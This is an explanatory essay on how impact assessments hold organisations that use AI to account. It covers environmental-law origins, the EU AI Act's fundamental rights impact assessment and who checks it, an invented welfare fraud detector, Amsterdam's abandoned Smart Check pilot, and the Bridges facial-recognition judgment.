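# Enforcement and oversight of AI systems beyond impact assessment

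## What is an impact assessment, and what does it leave undone?

An impact assessment is a structured document, written before an organisation uses a system, that sets out whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation will do about it. Governments in Europe, North America and Asia increasingly require one from organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) to make or prepare decisions about people, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to and whose benefits to stop. Usually the organisation that wants to use the system writes the assessment itself, so how well the requirement works depends in large part on whether anyone else reads the document, tests its claims, and can act when it is missing, poor or ignored. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, provides for both the assessment and the outside scrutiny, though large parts of it do not apply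 yet.

### A duty to study, from environmental law

Impact assessment comes from the United States, where the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must set out the likely effects, the unavoidable harm, the alternatives, and any resources that the project would permanently use up. NEPA does not require the agency to reach a particular decision after writing the statement.

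The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires US federal agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it, as a dispute over a ski resort showed. In the 1980s the Forest Service was considering a permit for a resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. Its study, almost 150 pages long, compared five levels of development and described steps that might limit the damage to air quality and to a herd of mule deer. Many of those steps were for the county or the state to take, and the Forest Service admitted that they were still only concepts. An appeals court held that the agency needed a detailed plan to reduce the harm before it could grant the permit. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed" agency action, not unwise action. Once it had properly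 studied the effects, the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if the entire deer herd would be lost.

The justices still expected the assessment to affect decisions, because officials would have the facts before committing money, and publication would warn other authorities of what was coming and let the public comment. But the impact statement only supplies facts, so any prohibition has to come from elsewhere. The justices pointed out that other statutes do set limits. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires agencies to ensure that their projects are unlikely to jeopardise a protected species.

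Courts can still send a bad impact statement back, but the Supreme Court has narrowed that route too. A lower court had overturned the approval of an 88-mile railway meant to carry crude oil out of Utah because the impact statement left out the effects of extra drilling and refining. In May 2025 the justices reversed that judgment 8–0, and the majority told courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a statement should cover and in how much detail. The majority opinion, as reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), describes an impact statement as "in essence, a report". How much the ruling changes is debatable. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes it as a modest tightening, because agencies already won most of these cases and courts can still step in where an agency missed something major or acted in bad faith.

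### From rivers and deer to data

European legislators applied the method to personal data in Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in ways that put people at high risk. Researchers and lawmakers in several countries then proposed algorithmic impact assessments, in which the developer of an automated system studies its consequences and reports on them. The AI Act adds the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to a scholarly introduction to the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, public authorities must carry one out before using a high-risk system, and so must organisations that score people's creditworthiness or price their insurance.

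Impact assessment lost some of its public scrutiny when it moved from environmental law to data protection. An American agency publishes its environmental statement in draft and again in final form, and has to respond to its critics. The GDPR does not oblige anyone to publish a DPIA. The facts are also harder for outsiders to get at, because a critic can go and count deer but usually cannot get into a company's model. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, point out that the developer has to do most or all of the documenting and so chooses which features and consequences to record. They add that a company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew about, which gives it a reason not to look very hard.

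### What accountability requires

Political scientists distinguish fairly precisely between reporting on conduct and restraining it. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a regulator or a journalist.

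Bovens uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" sounds too much like fines. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets results by exposing a failure that parliament or a minister then acts on. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition and count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens keeps them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if no one imposes it, separates being held to account from merely handing over information.

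The definition excludes much of what organisations call accountability. Publishing a document is not enough, since there may be no particular body that will examine it. Consulting the public to inform a decision is not enough either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens grants that the line between consultation and accountability is blurred, since people who expect to answer for a decision later may take more care when making it.

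An impact assessment meets only one part of this definition, the explanation, and does so imperfectly. It describes a plan, because the system is not yet in use and there is little conduct to explain. If the assessment is filed away unread, it explains nothing to anyone. The questions, judgement and consequences all require a forum with the authority and staff to supply them. Even if the definition did not include sanctions, an unread assessment would not meet it, because a debate also needs a second party.

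Metcalf and colleagues think accountability needs more than an actor and a forum. They argue that a regulator that relies on developers for its information will come to share the developers' view of what matters, so the public needs a way to hold the regulator to account as well. Their model is environmental assessment, where citizens can challenge an agency's work in court. The argument is good, but the example is weaker than it was in 2022 because the Supreme Court has since told judges to defer more to agencies in such cases. Challenges over AI were already difficult, because American courts tend to want proof of a particular injury to a particular person and often do not recognise harms that algorithms do to groups.

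### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that buys a credit-scoring product is a deployer, and the firm that made the product is its provider.

The Act then sorts systems by risk. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists four classes:

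- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans these practices.
- High risk: the Act allows these systems under strict duties. One group consists of uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The other consists of AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.
- Transparency risk: people must be able to tell, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic image.
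- Minimal risk: the Act adds almost nothing.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which developers can build into many systems. These rules bind the model's provider and are stricter for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Enforcement is split between national authorities and the European Commission. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, sometimes with an independent testing organisation (a notified body). Once the system is on the market or in use, a national market surveillance authority can demand documents, examine the system and impose fines. The Commission, through its AI Office, alone oversees general-purpose models. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of July 2026 also put the AI Office in charge of two kinds of AI system, with some exceptions: those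 whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee deployers outside the provider's corporate group.

The same regulation moved the law's deadlines. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and so was the naming of national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, but Marcelin notes that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries. The calendar below combines the amended law with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

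| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that produces sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
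| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is in the part of the EU AI Act that was postponed, so as of December 2026 the Act does not yet require any deployer in the EU to write one.

### A city buys a fraud detector

Take an invented city that handles 40,000 claims for housing benefit a year. Early in 2028 it buys a newly launched system that scores each claim for the risk of fraud. The company that built it is the provider and the city is the deployer. The Act counts as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and the city's lawyers conclude that this is one of them. The company trained it on old claims and used no general-purpose model, so the national market surveillance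 authority supervises both parties. (The launch date matters. Under the amended law, if the company had sold its first copy in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, the city could have bought the same product in 2028 and waited until August 2030 to comply.)

In its FRIA, the benefits office names claimants as the people at risk and notes that the system may flag those with irregular earnings or foreign documents more often than others. It promises that an official will review every flag before any payment stops. It reuses material from its DPIA for the passages on personal data, as the 2026 amendments allow. It also repeats the company's accuracy figure of 95 per cent, and the director signs the assessment.

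That figure can be true but misleading. Suppose that 2 per cent of the 40,000 claims, or 800, are fraudulent, and that the system catches 600 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 39,200 honest claims, or 1,960. It has then judged 37,840 claims correctly, or about 95 per cent, but more than three quarters of the 2,560 claims it flagged are honest.

Other kinds of scrutiny might have caught this. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) complains that people use the terms for them interchangeably, and suggests distinguishing them by their purpose, their breadth, and the examiner's independence. In the city's impact assessment, the office asked itself a broad question, what might go wrong. An evaluation would be much narrower. It would involve running the system on several thousand closed cases whose outcomes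 the city already knows and counting the false flags, for all claimants and then for each group. A conformity assessment demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements (*Article 3*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The company is responsible for it and can do it alone, because among the Annex III uses only biometric systems currently involve a notified body. In an audit, someone examines the system or the benefits office against stated criteria and reaches a finding that others, such as the city council or a court, can rely on. Bogen notes that the word "audit" usually implies some independence, though how much varies greatly.

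The director's signature alone doesn't guarantee any of these. Someone still has to check the FRIA's claims, including the accuracy figure and the promise of human review. The system produces about 49 flags a week. If one official handles them all between other duties and confirms nearly every one, the city has formally kept its promise, but the claimants have gained very little.

Some failures could not have been written down in advance. Suppose the company updates the software in the autumn, and the new version begins to flag people who are paid weekly. Each claimant sees only their own letter. The benefits office sees a rise in suspected fraud and may well welcome it. The company sees nothing unless the city sends back the results of its investigations. Until somebody puts this information together, nobody knows about the failure, so a regulator can't act on it.

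When somebody does, an authority must be able to order the city to change the threshold, or the company to withdraw the update, and to enforce that order while the two dispute whose fault it is. If the office skipped the assessment, or wrote it and then ignored it, there must also be a penalty that a benefits director would notice. By this time, a woman who did nothing wrong has gone eleven weeks without housing benefit and owes her landlord the rent. She needs a decision she can challenge, the benefit she was owed, and a correction to the file that lists her as a suspect, none of which a fine on the city would give her.

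## Do impact assessments restrain the organisations that write them?

Impact assessments sometimes restrain the organisations that write them, mainly when the organisation already wanted restraint or when someone outside can compel it. Two critiques from 2021 help explain why the effect is uneven. One covers what assessors choose to measure, and the other covers what companies do with loosely worded duties. Both draw heavily on experience with older kinds of regulation. The evidence about AI is thinner, but it includes interviews in five EU countries, a fraud detector that Amsterdam built and abandoned, and a British judgment on police use of facial recognition.

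### Impacts and harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, start from the premise that nobody observes an impact directly. An assessor has to compare conditions with the project to imagined conditions without it, using categories chosen beforehand. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much of a pollutant will reach a river, but that estimate is only a proxy for the harm people suffer, such as illness or a crop they cannot eat.

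A proxy is useful while it stays close to the harm, but it is likely to drift. Harm depends on a person's circumstances, whereas an organisation wants figures it can compare across projects. The people who suffer most usually have the least say over the categories. Once a figure becomes the target, staff can improve it without helping anyone. The invented benefits office used an accuracy rate of 95 per cent as its proxy, which did not capture the harm of going eleven weeks without housing benefit.

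The argument then turns to power. If the organisation picks the measure and also judges the result, nobody is in a position to object that the measure is a bad one. So Metcalf and colleagues, like Bovens, insist on a forum, and theirs must have the power to order changes or provide a remedy. They also want the organisation and the forum to justify to each other how they chose their measures. That is harder than it sounds, because a regulator with hundreds of filings to read will want standard figures too. (Canada's federal assessment, a scored questionnaire, has drawn criticism for being shallow in just this way.)

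In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar. Critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The consultants described the impact on the right to security as a risk that accounts used to incite violence "may not be identified and removed". They mentioned genocide twice, both times in passages about helpful things Facebook had done or could do, and left out the refugee crisis. No outside body imposed firm consequences.

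Facebook did remove pages and accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including the commander-in-chief's, and Metcalf and colleagues attribute this partly to public pressure and partly to the assessment. The example shows clearly how an assessor can describe a catastrophe in terms that hide it. But because the assessment was voluntary and came after the violence, it is weak evidence about a legal duty to assess a system before use.

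### A vague duty inside a company

The law professor Andrew Selbst argues in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that a duty to assess impacts has to be fairly open-ended, because systems differ so much and the regulator depends on the builders' knowledge. But staff interpret such a duty according to what their employer already cares about, which in a company means profit, efficiency and avoiding lawsuits. The company then sets up something visible, such as an ethics office or a checklist, that can satisfy an inspector without changing the product.

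Most of the evidence on this question comes from other areas of law. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers subject to anti-discrimination law preferred to talk about diversity, which they could defend as good for business. Judges came to accept personnel offices and training courses as signs of compliance, even where workplaces stayed unequal. Ari Waldman found that technology companies took data security more seriously than their customers' privacy because security had a clearer effect on profits. Specialists in social impact assessment complain that developers often write assessments that only just meet the regulator's minimum.

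Selbst also discusses contrary research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of ordinary corporate risk analysis. Translating a legal duty into business language can therefore weaken the duty or get it funded. Which happens probably depends on what the company stands to lose by neglecting it, including any fine for a missing DPIA.

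Selbst still thinks the duty is useful. In the published version of his article, he gives assessments two purposes: to make builders think about harm early, and to leave a record of what they decided and why. He expects the early thinking to improve systems only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He thinks the record is worth having whatever the motive, because legislators still know too little about how design choices cause harm to write good rules. He writes mainly about private companies, but notes that public agencies also bend policies towards their main mission, which for a fraud unit would be finding fraud.

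### What developers and users look for

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports on 38 interviews about what people who make and use high-risk AI systems assess in practice. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025 in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with people at organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The systems were for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They included tools that rank job applicants, test children's reading, or estimate whether a complaint to the police is false.

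None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly assessed data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk, and some also checked for bias. Much of this was informal. One deployer working on asylum described it as an "unspoken" premise that the system did not compromise the rights to asylum and a fair trial. One provider had not written internal guidelines on fundamental rights because customers showed too little interest.

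The gaps were often in the right most obviously at stake:

| Area | A right that no provider or deployer mentioned |
|---|---|
| Education | Education |
| Employment | Freedom to choose an occupation and to work |
| Law enforcement | Presumption of innocence and the right to a defence |
| Public benefits | Social security and social assistance |

(One provider of a benefits system did bring up the possible loss of income, which comes close.)

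Some of the interviews fit the two critiques closely. A company using AI in employment had measured bias by age and gender, which made staff more aware of the problem but led to no new process or policy. The deployer of a system that scores prisoners for risk pointed to two audits that had found no bias in the variables the system used, but an expert told the researchers that it appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher scores. Both could be right if the auditors looked only at those variables and ethnicity was not among them.

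The agency warns that its small sample does not represent all providers and deployers. The interviews also took place before the FRIA duty applied, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the duty works. They do suggest that legal duties direct organisations' attention. Interviewees handled data protection most routinely, and it was also the one subject for which EU law already required an assessment. Awareness of discrimination had grown since the agency's similar study in 2020, and one provider of recruitment software attributed the new interest in fairness to scandals.

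Many interviewees also did not know what to look for. They asked for templates, examples and training, and a Dutch pilot of a human rights assessment had already found that some government bodies lacked the expertise to complete one. This complicates Selbst's account, in which organisations reshape the duty to suit themselves. A good template would help an official who has never thought about the right to education, but it would do little about a company that does not want to find problems. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights therefore concludes that self-assessment works only alongside well-resourced independent oversight.

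### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did nearly everything that advocates of assessment recommend, so ignorance and indifference do not explain what happened there. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications and flag those that deserved investigation. It had reason to be careful. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to profile them, and the scandal brought down the national government in 2021. By a city adviser's figures, more than half of Amsterdam's own investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing.

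In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* reconstruct the project from several versions of the model and the city's data. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity.

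Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, an assessment of human rights and algorithms, and an AI impact assessment. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and people who speak for them, objected to the system. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age as one of them. In March 2022 the committee argued that the system was disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications are fraudulent. It asked the city to abandon the system, but the city continued.

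It defined fairness as each group having the same chance of being wrongly investigated. Unusually, it applied this test to its caseworkers as well as to the model. When the first model failed, the team changed the weight given to past cases from different groups in the training data. The corrected model then scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that the register dates from April to July 2023. A member of staff also reviewed each application.

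| Who or what flagged applications | Wrongly flagged more often | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals; women | The benchmark for the model |
| First model, May 2022 | Applicants with a non-Western nationality, nearly twice as often as those with a Western one; men, 14 per cent more often | |
| Corrected model, in tests | Neither Dutch nor non-Dutch nationals | 20 per cent more accurate in internal tests |
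| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch nationals; women | Flagged more applications, not fewer; no better than caseworkers at choosing them |

Some of the reversal may be due to chance, since dividing 1,600 applications by sex, nationality and outcome leaves small groups. The project's manager wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing but admitted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the city council that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been "very difficult to justify". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

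The written assessments had not predicted the failure. The city found it by running the model on real applications and checking for bias and accuracy, as it had said it would. The assessments may deserve some credit for that, because the register lists close monitoring during the pilot among the precautions. But as Hilde Weerts points out in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site), people can really determine that discrimination exists only after it has occurred.

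The episode supports Metcalf and colleagues on the choice of measures. Amsterdam measured how evenly it spread wrongful investigations, but the Participation Council objected to running such an experiment on applicants at all, and no error rate could settle that objection. City councillors might have debated it, but they heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin. The Participation Council opposed the project from the start but could only give advice. The project was stopped by a politician who had to defend it in public.

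Selbst's account fits Amsterdam only partly. He expects better design from organisations like Amsterdam, and the city did improve its design, but the model still failed. Other organisations were less conscientious. Rotterdam told the reporters for Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that it had never run code to test whether its fraud model singled out vulnerable groups. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

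The process remained unfair after Amsterdam ended the pilot and went back to its caseworkers. In the city's own test, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### A court reads a DPIA

The city of Amsterdam judged its own project, but in Wales the courts judged South Wales Police's use of cameras that scan the faces of passers-by and compare them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the practice after encountering the cameras in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018. A lower court ruled for the police in 2019 and found their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) adequate.

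In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales overturned that ruling. It held that the force's policies gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the intrusion on privacy lacked a proper legal basis. The DPIA, which British data protection law required, assumed that the force was respecting the right to privacy. Because that assumption was wrong, the court held that the DPIA had neither assessed the risks properly nor set out the measures needed to deal with them.

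The force had also breached its separate duty to consider equality. It had never satisfied itself that the software did not make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer would not disclose its training data. The judges held that a public authority has to investigate possible bias itself, and that a supplier's trade secrets do not relieve it of that duty. They did not find that the software was biased.

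The finding on the DPIA followed from the gap in the police policies, so the case does not establish that judges will go through a risk analysis line by line and reject a weak one. As with NEPA, the limits on the police came from other laws, in this case privacy and equality law. The court also rejected Bridges's argument that the use of the cameras had been disproportionate. He won a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully more than two and a half years after he first encountered the cameras. The police later resumed live facial recognition under revised policies.

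Still, the police had put their mistaken assumption in writing, so an opponent could challenge it and a court could rule on it. This is the best answer to the worry that organisations will record only what suits them. Readers can also see what a slanted assessment leaves out.

### The case for the duty

Besides one court case, defenders of impact assessment can point to evidence that early questions change systems. Amsterdam's first bias test exposed a serious problem before the model had scored any live applications, and talking to benefit recipients led the designers to remove age from the model. In the Fundamental Rights Agency's interviews, a deployer of the reading test realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home, and asked the provider to adjust the texts and let teachers register those children for a separate analysis. There is little sign that a legal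 duty prompted the change in either case, which is what Selbst would predict.

The value of the record is clearer. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, agencies elsewhere had resisted the reporters' requests for months or years, but Amsterdam immediately handed over everything they asked for. The reporters could therefore check the city's bias figures themselves. They also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not looked for.

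But records need to be kept up to date. Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register was last updated in September 2025, and it listed Smart Check as out of use. The entry still described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process and choosing cases better than staff, although the pilot had shown otherwise two years earlier. A resident who relied on the register would conclude that the city had stopped using a model that worked.

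Defenders also say that assessment sometimes stops a bad project. Smart Check is their best example, if "assessment" includes the live trial as well as the documents. Officials who drop an idea early in a DPIA rarely publish anything about it, so the known cases probably understate this effect. Assessments that changed nothing are just as easy to miss. Rotterdam's failure to test its model, for example, came to light because reporters asked.

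## What does the EU AI Act require of an assessment, and who checks it?

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, and to send the results to the national market surveillance authority. The authority will therefore receive these documents automatically, unlike the reporters in Amsterdam, who had to ask for them. But the Act does not require the authority to approve, reply to or publish an assessment. Once the duty applies, from December 2027, a benefits office could submit its FRIA and start using the system on the same day.

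### Which deployers must write one

Many organisations that use "high-risk" AI do not have this duty. Under the amended text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, it applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. Public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, must assess almost any Annex III system they use. (The Act's preamble gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of these services.) Other private organisations need a FRIA only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

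Under Article 27, a private company that ranks job applicants with AI does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a city hall using the same software does. A public hospital does not need one for a diagnostic system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 27 also exempts AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as the water or gas supply.

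Many older systems are also exempt. The August 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities, and the European Union's amending regulation sets no end date for private banks and insurers. A bank that uses a credit-scoring product from 2026 does not have to complete a FRIA for it until someone significantly changes the product's design.

A provider can also decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk despite falling within an Annex III area, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task. The system then does not count as high-risk, and its deployers have no obligations under Article 27. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, so the company that sold the fraud detector to our invented city could not use it.

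### What the city has to write down

Article 27 lists six things that a FRIA must contain. The benefits office might answer like this:

| Required content | The benefits office's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | The software scores each housing benefit claim for the risk of fraud, and an official investigates the claims it flags |
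| For how long and how often | Every working day for three years, on about 40,000 claims a year |
| The groups of people it is likely to affect | Claimants, especially those with irregular earnings or foreign documents |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups, taking account of the provider's information | Wrongful suspicion and late payments, though the company reports 95 per cent accuracy |
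| How human oversight will work | An official reviews every flag before any payment stops |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints | A manager hears complaints and can restore a payment |

These answers cover every heading and would fit on two pages. They do not show whether the city needs the system, or whether a few more caseworkers would find the same fraud with less harm, because Article 27 does not require the deployer to address either question. Amsterdam's Participation Council raised that objection to Smart Check. The last heading covers what happens after someone has been hurt. Apart from human oversight, the list does not expressly call for measures to prevent the harm, and no level of risk requires the deployer to give up the project.

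The deployer also does not have to test anything. The office can copy the company's accuracy figure without working out that most of the people flagged will be honest. The 2026 amendments allow deployers of high-risk systems, exceptionally, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias, but only if this is strictly necessary, other data would not be enough, and they delete the data afterwards. The city could therefore check whether wrongful flags fall more heavily on an ethnic minority, although the new provision expressly creates no obligation to do so.

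The FRIA covers the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has already made. This will help a small town with no specialist staff, but it also means a provider could give every customer the same text, with the same gaps.

After that, the deployer must update the information if it "considers" that something on the list has changed. In the invented city, the system began flagging weekly-paid workers after a software update, which changed both the affected groups and the risks. The benefits office had not noticed, so it had no reason to think the information was out of date. Even if it had noticed and updated the information, Article 27 would not clearly have required it to send the new version to the authority.

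### The draft template

Deployers will write their answers on an official form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a draft of the form that the AI Office published on 16 November 2026. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to the draft, whose questions follow the structure of the legal list. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do an assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations.

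Anyone can comment on the draft form until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to try it on one of their own systems. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to turn it into an online tool.

A trial of this kind can test whether deployers understand the questions. It is harder, but more important, to test whether an authority could pick out the weak forms among several hundred completed ones. If the form invited short, standard answers, every FRIA would look much the same.

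How the form grades risks will matter too. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero set out the main elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). His *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises EU-funded researchers, though the Commission stresses that the advice is not official guidance. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, the method in that advice rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numerical scores or averaging across rights.

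The ban on averaging is sensible. Suppose the fraud detector has little effect on claimants' freedom of expression, family life or privacy, but a severe effect on their right to social assistance. Averaged over the four rights, the system looks fairly harmless, even if a claimant goes eleven weeks without housing benefit.

Data protection specialists in Catalonia have produced their own assessment tools without waiting for Brussels. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the region's data protection authority, APDCAT, has released a free desktop program that also rates each affected right separately. A 64-page Catalan form, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, combines the FRIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). It puts necessity, proportionality and the opinions of the people concerned in the data protection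 part, where existing law calls for them.

### What filing sets in motion

After finishing the assessment, the deployer notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits the completed form. Article 27 sets no deadline for this and no waiting period afterwards.

Under the EU AI Act, an authority may allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The deployer must still do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but may be exempt from notifying the authority of the results. The authority will know that the system exists, since it gave permission, but it may never see the deployer's account of the risks.

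Once the deployer submits the form, the law ordinarily requires nothing further of anyone. The authority can read it, ask for more documents or do nothing. Equality and rights bodies can ask the authority for the form. A deployer that doesn't submit one has broken the law and can face a penalty under national rules, but the authority first has to know that the deployer is using the system.

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system when it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A frank FRIA could supply that reason. If the benefits office wrote that three quarters of the flagged claimants would be honest and that one official would review all the flags, the authority would find it hard to justify doing nothing. It would have no such difficulty with the version that gives the 95 per cent figure. Deployers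 therefore have some incentive to write bland assessments, and only an authority that reads them critically can counter that incentive.

Article 35 of the GDPR, by contrast, specifically requires a DPIA for extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. Our city would almost certainly need one, and that duty already applies. The DPIA must describe the processing, assess its necessity, proportionality and risks, and set out measures to address those risks.

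Under Article 36 of the GDPR, if the risk would remain high despite those measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, for example because the organisation has not reduced the risk enough, it must give written advice within eight weeks, or 14 if it extends the deadline. It can also use its other powers, including banning the processing.

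If the city concludes in its DPIA that claimants will still face a high risk, it has to consult the data protection authority before going ahead, whereas the same conclusion in its FRIA only requires it to send in the form. The difference is smaller in practice, because the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high. An office that counts its single overworked reviewer as an adequate safeguard will conclude that the risk is low and consult no one. But if an organisation honestly reports a high risk in a DPIA, someone has to read it, which is not true of a FRIA.

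### What the public can see

Article 27 does not require anyone to publish a FRIA, but part of it becomes public through registration under Article 49(3), which the law firm Taylor Wessing lists among deployers' duties. Before using an Annex III system, a public authority must register that use in an EU database. The entry includes the authority's name, a link to the provider's entry, and summaries of the findings of the FRIA and any DPIA. The authority must keep the entry up to date.

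A resident of the invented city could therefore look up the fraud detector and read a summary written by the benefits office. No rule requires anyone to compare that summary with the full document. The summary would probably include the accuracy figure, but it would not include the calculation that shows how little the figure means, because nobody has done that calculation.

Private banks and insurers do not have to register their use, so their FRIAs go only to the authority. Entries for police, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the database, and the deployer does not have to enter the two summaries even there. There are reasons for secrecy in some police work, but the people these systems affect are often the least able to find out about them in any other way.

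The 2026 amendments also reduced what the public can learn about systems exempt from the high-risk rules. A provider that uses the exception for systems without significant risk must still register the system and state which condition for the exception it relies on. It no longer has to list the countries where it sells the system or enter a short summary of its reasons, which was the most useful part of the entry. The preamble to the amending regulation describes this as more proportionate and notes that the provider must still document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. Journalists and tenants' associations have no such right.

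### The company's checks and the city's

By the time the city starts on its FRIA, the company should already have examined the product twice. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to manage risks throughout the life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design where it can, test the system, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. A deployer writing a FRIA does not have to make that last judgement. The second examination is the conformity assessment under Article 43. For a benefits system, the company checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration, and puts the CE mark on the product.

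The city learns the results from the instructions for use, which must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. The city must take this information into account in its FRIA. If the company has supplied only one overall figure, the city will probably repeat it unless someone there knows to ask for figures on false flags in each group.

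Very little information passes from the city back to the company. Article 27 does not require the city to show the company its FRIA, and a FRIA that raises serious concerns does not reopen the conformity assessment. Yet the city knows things the company could not have known when it tested the product, such as how many of the city's claimants are paid weekly and how much time the reviewing official really has.

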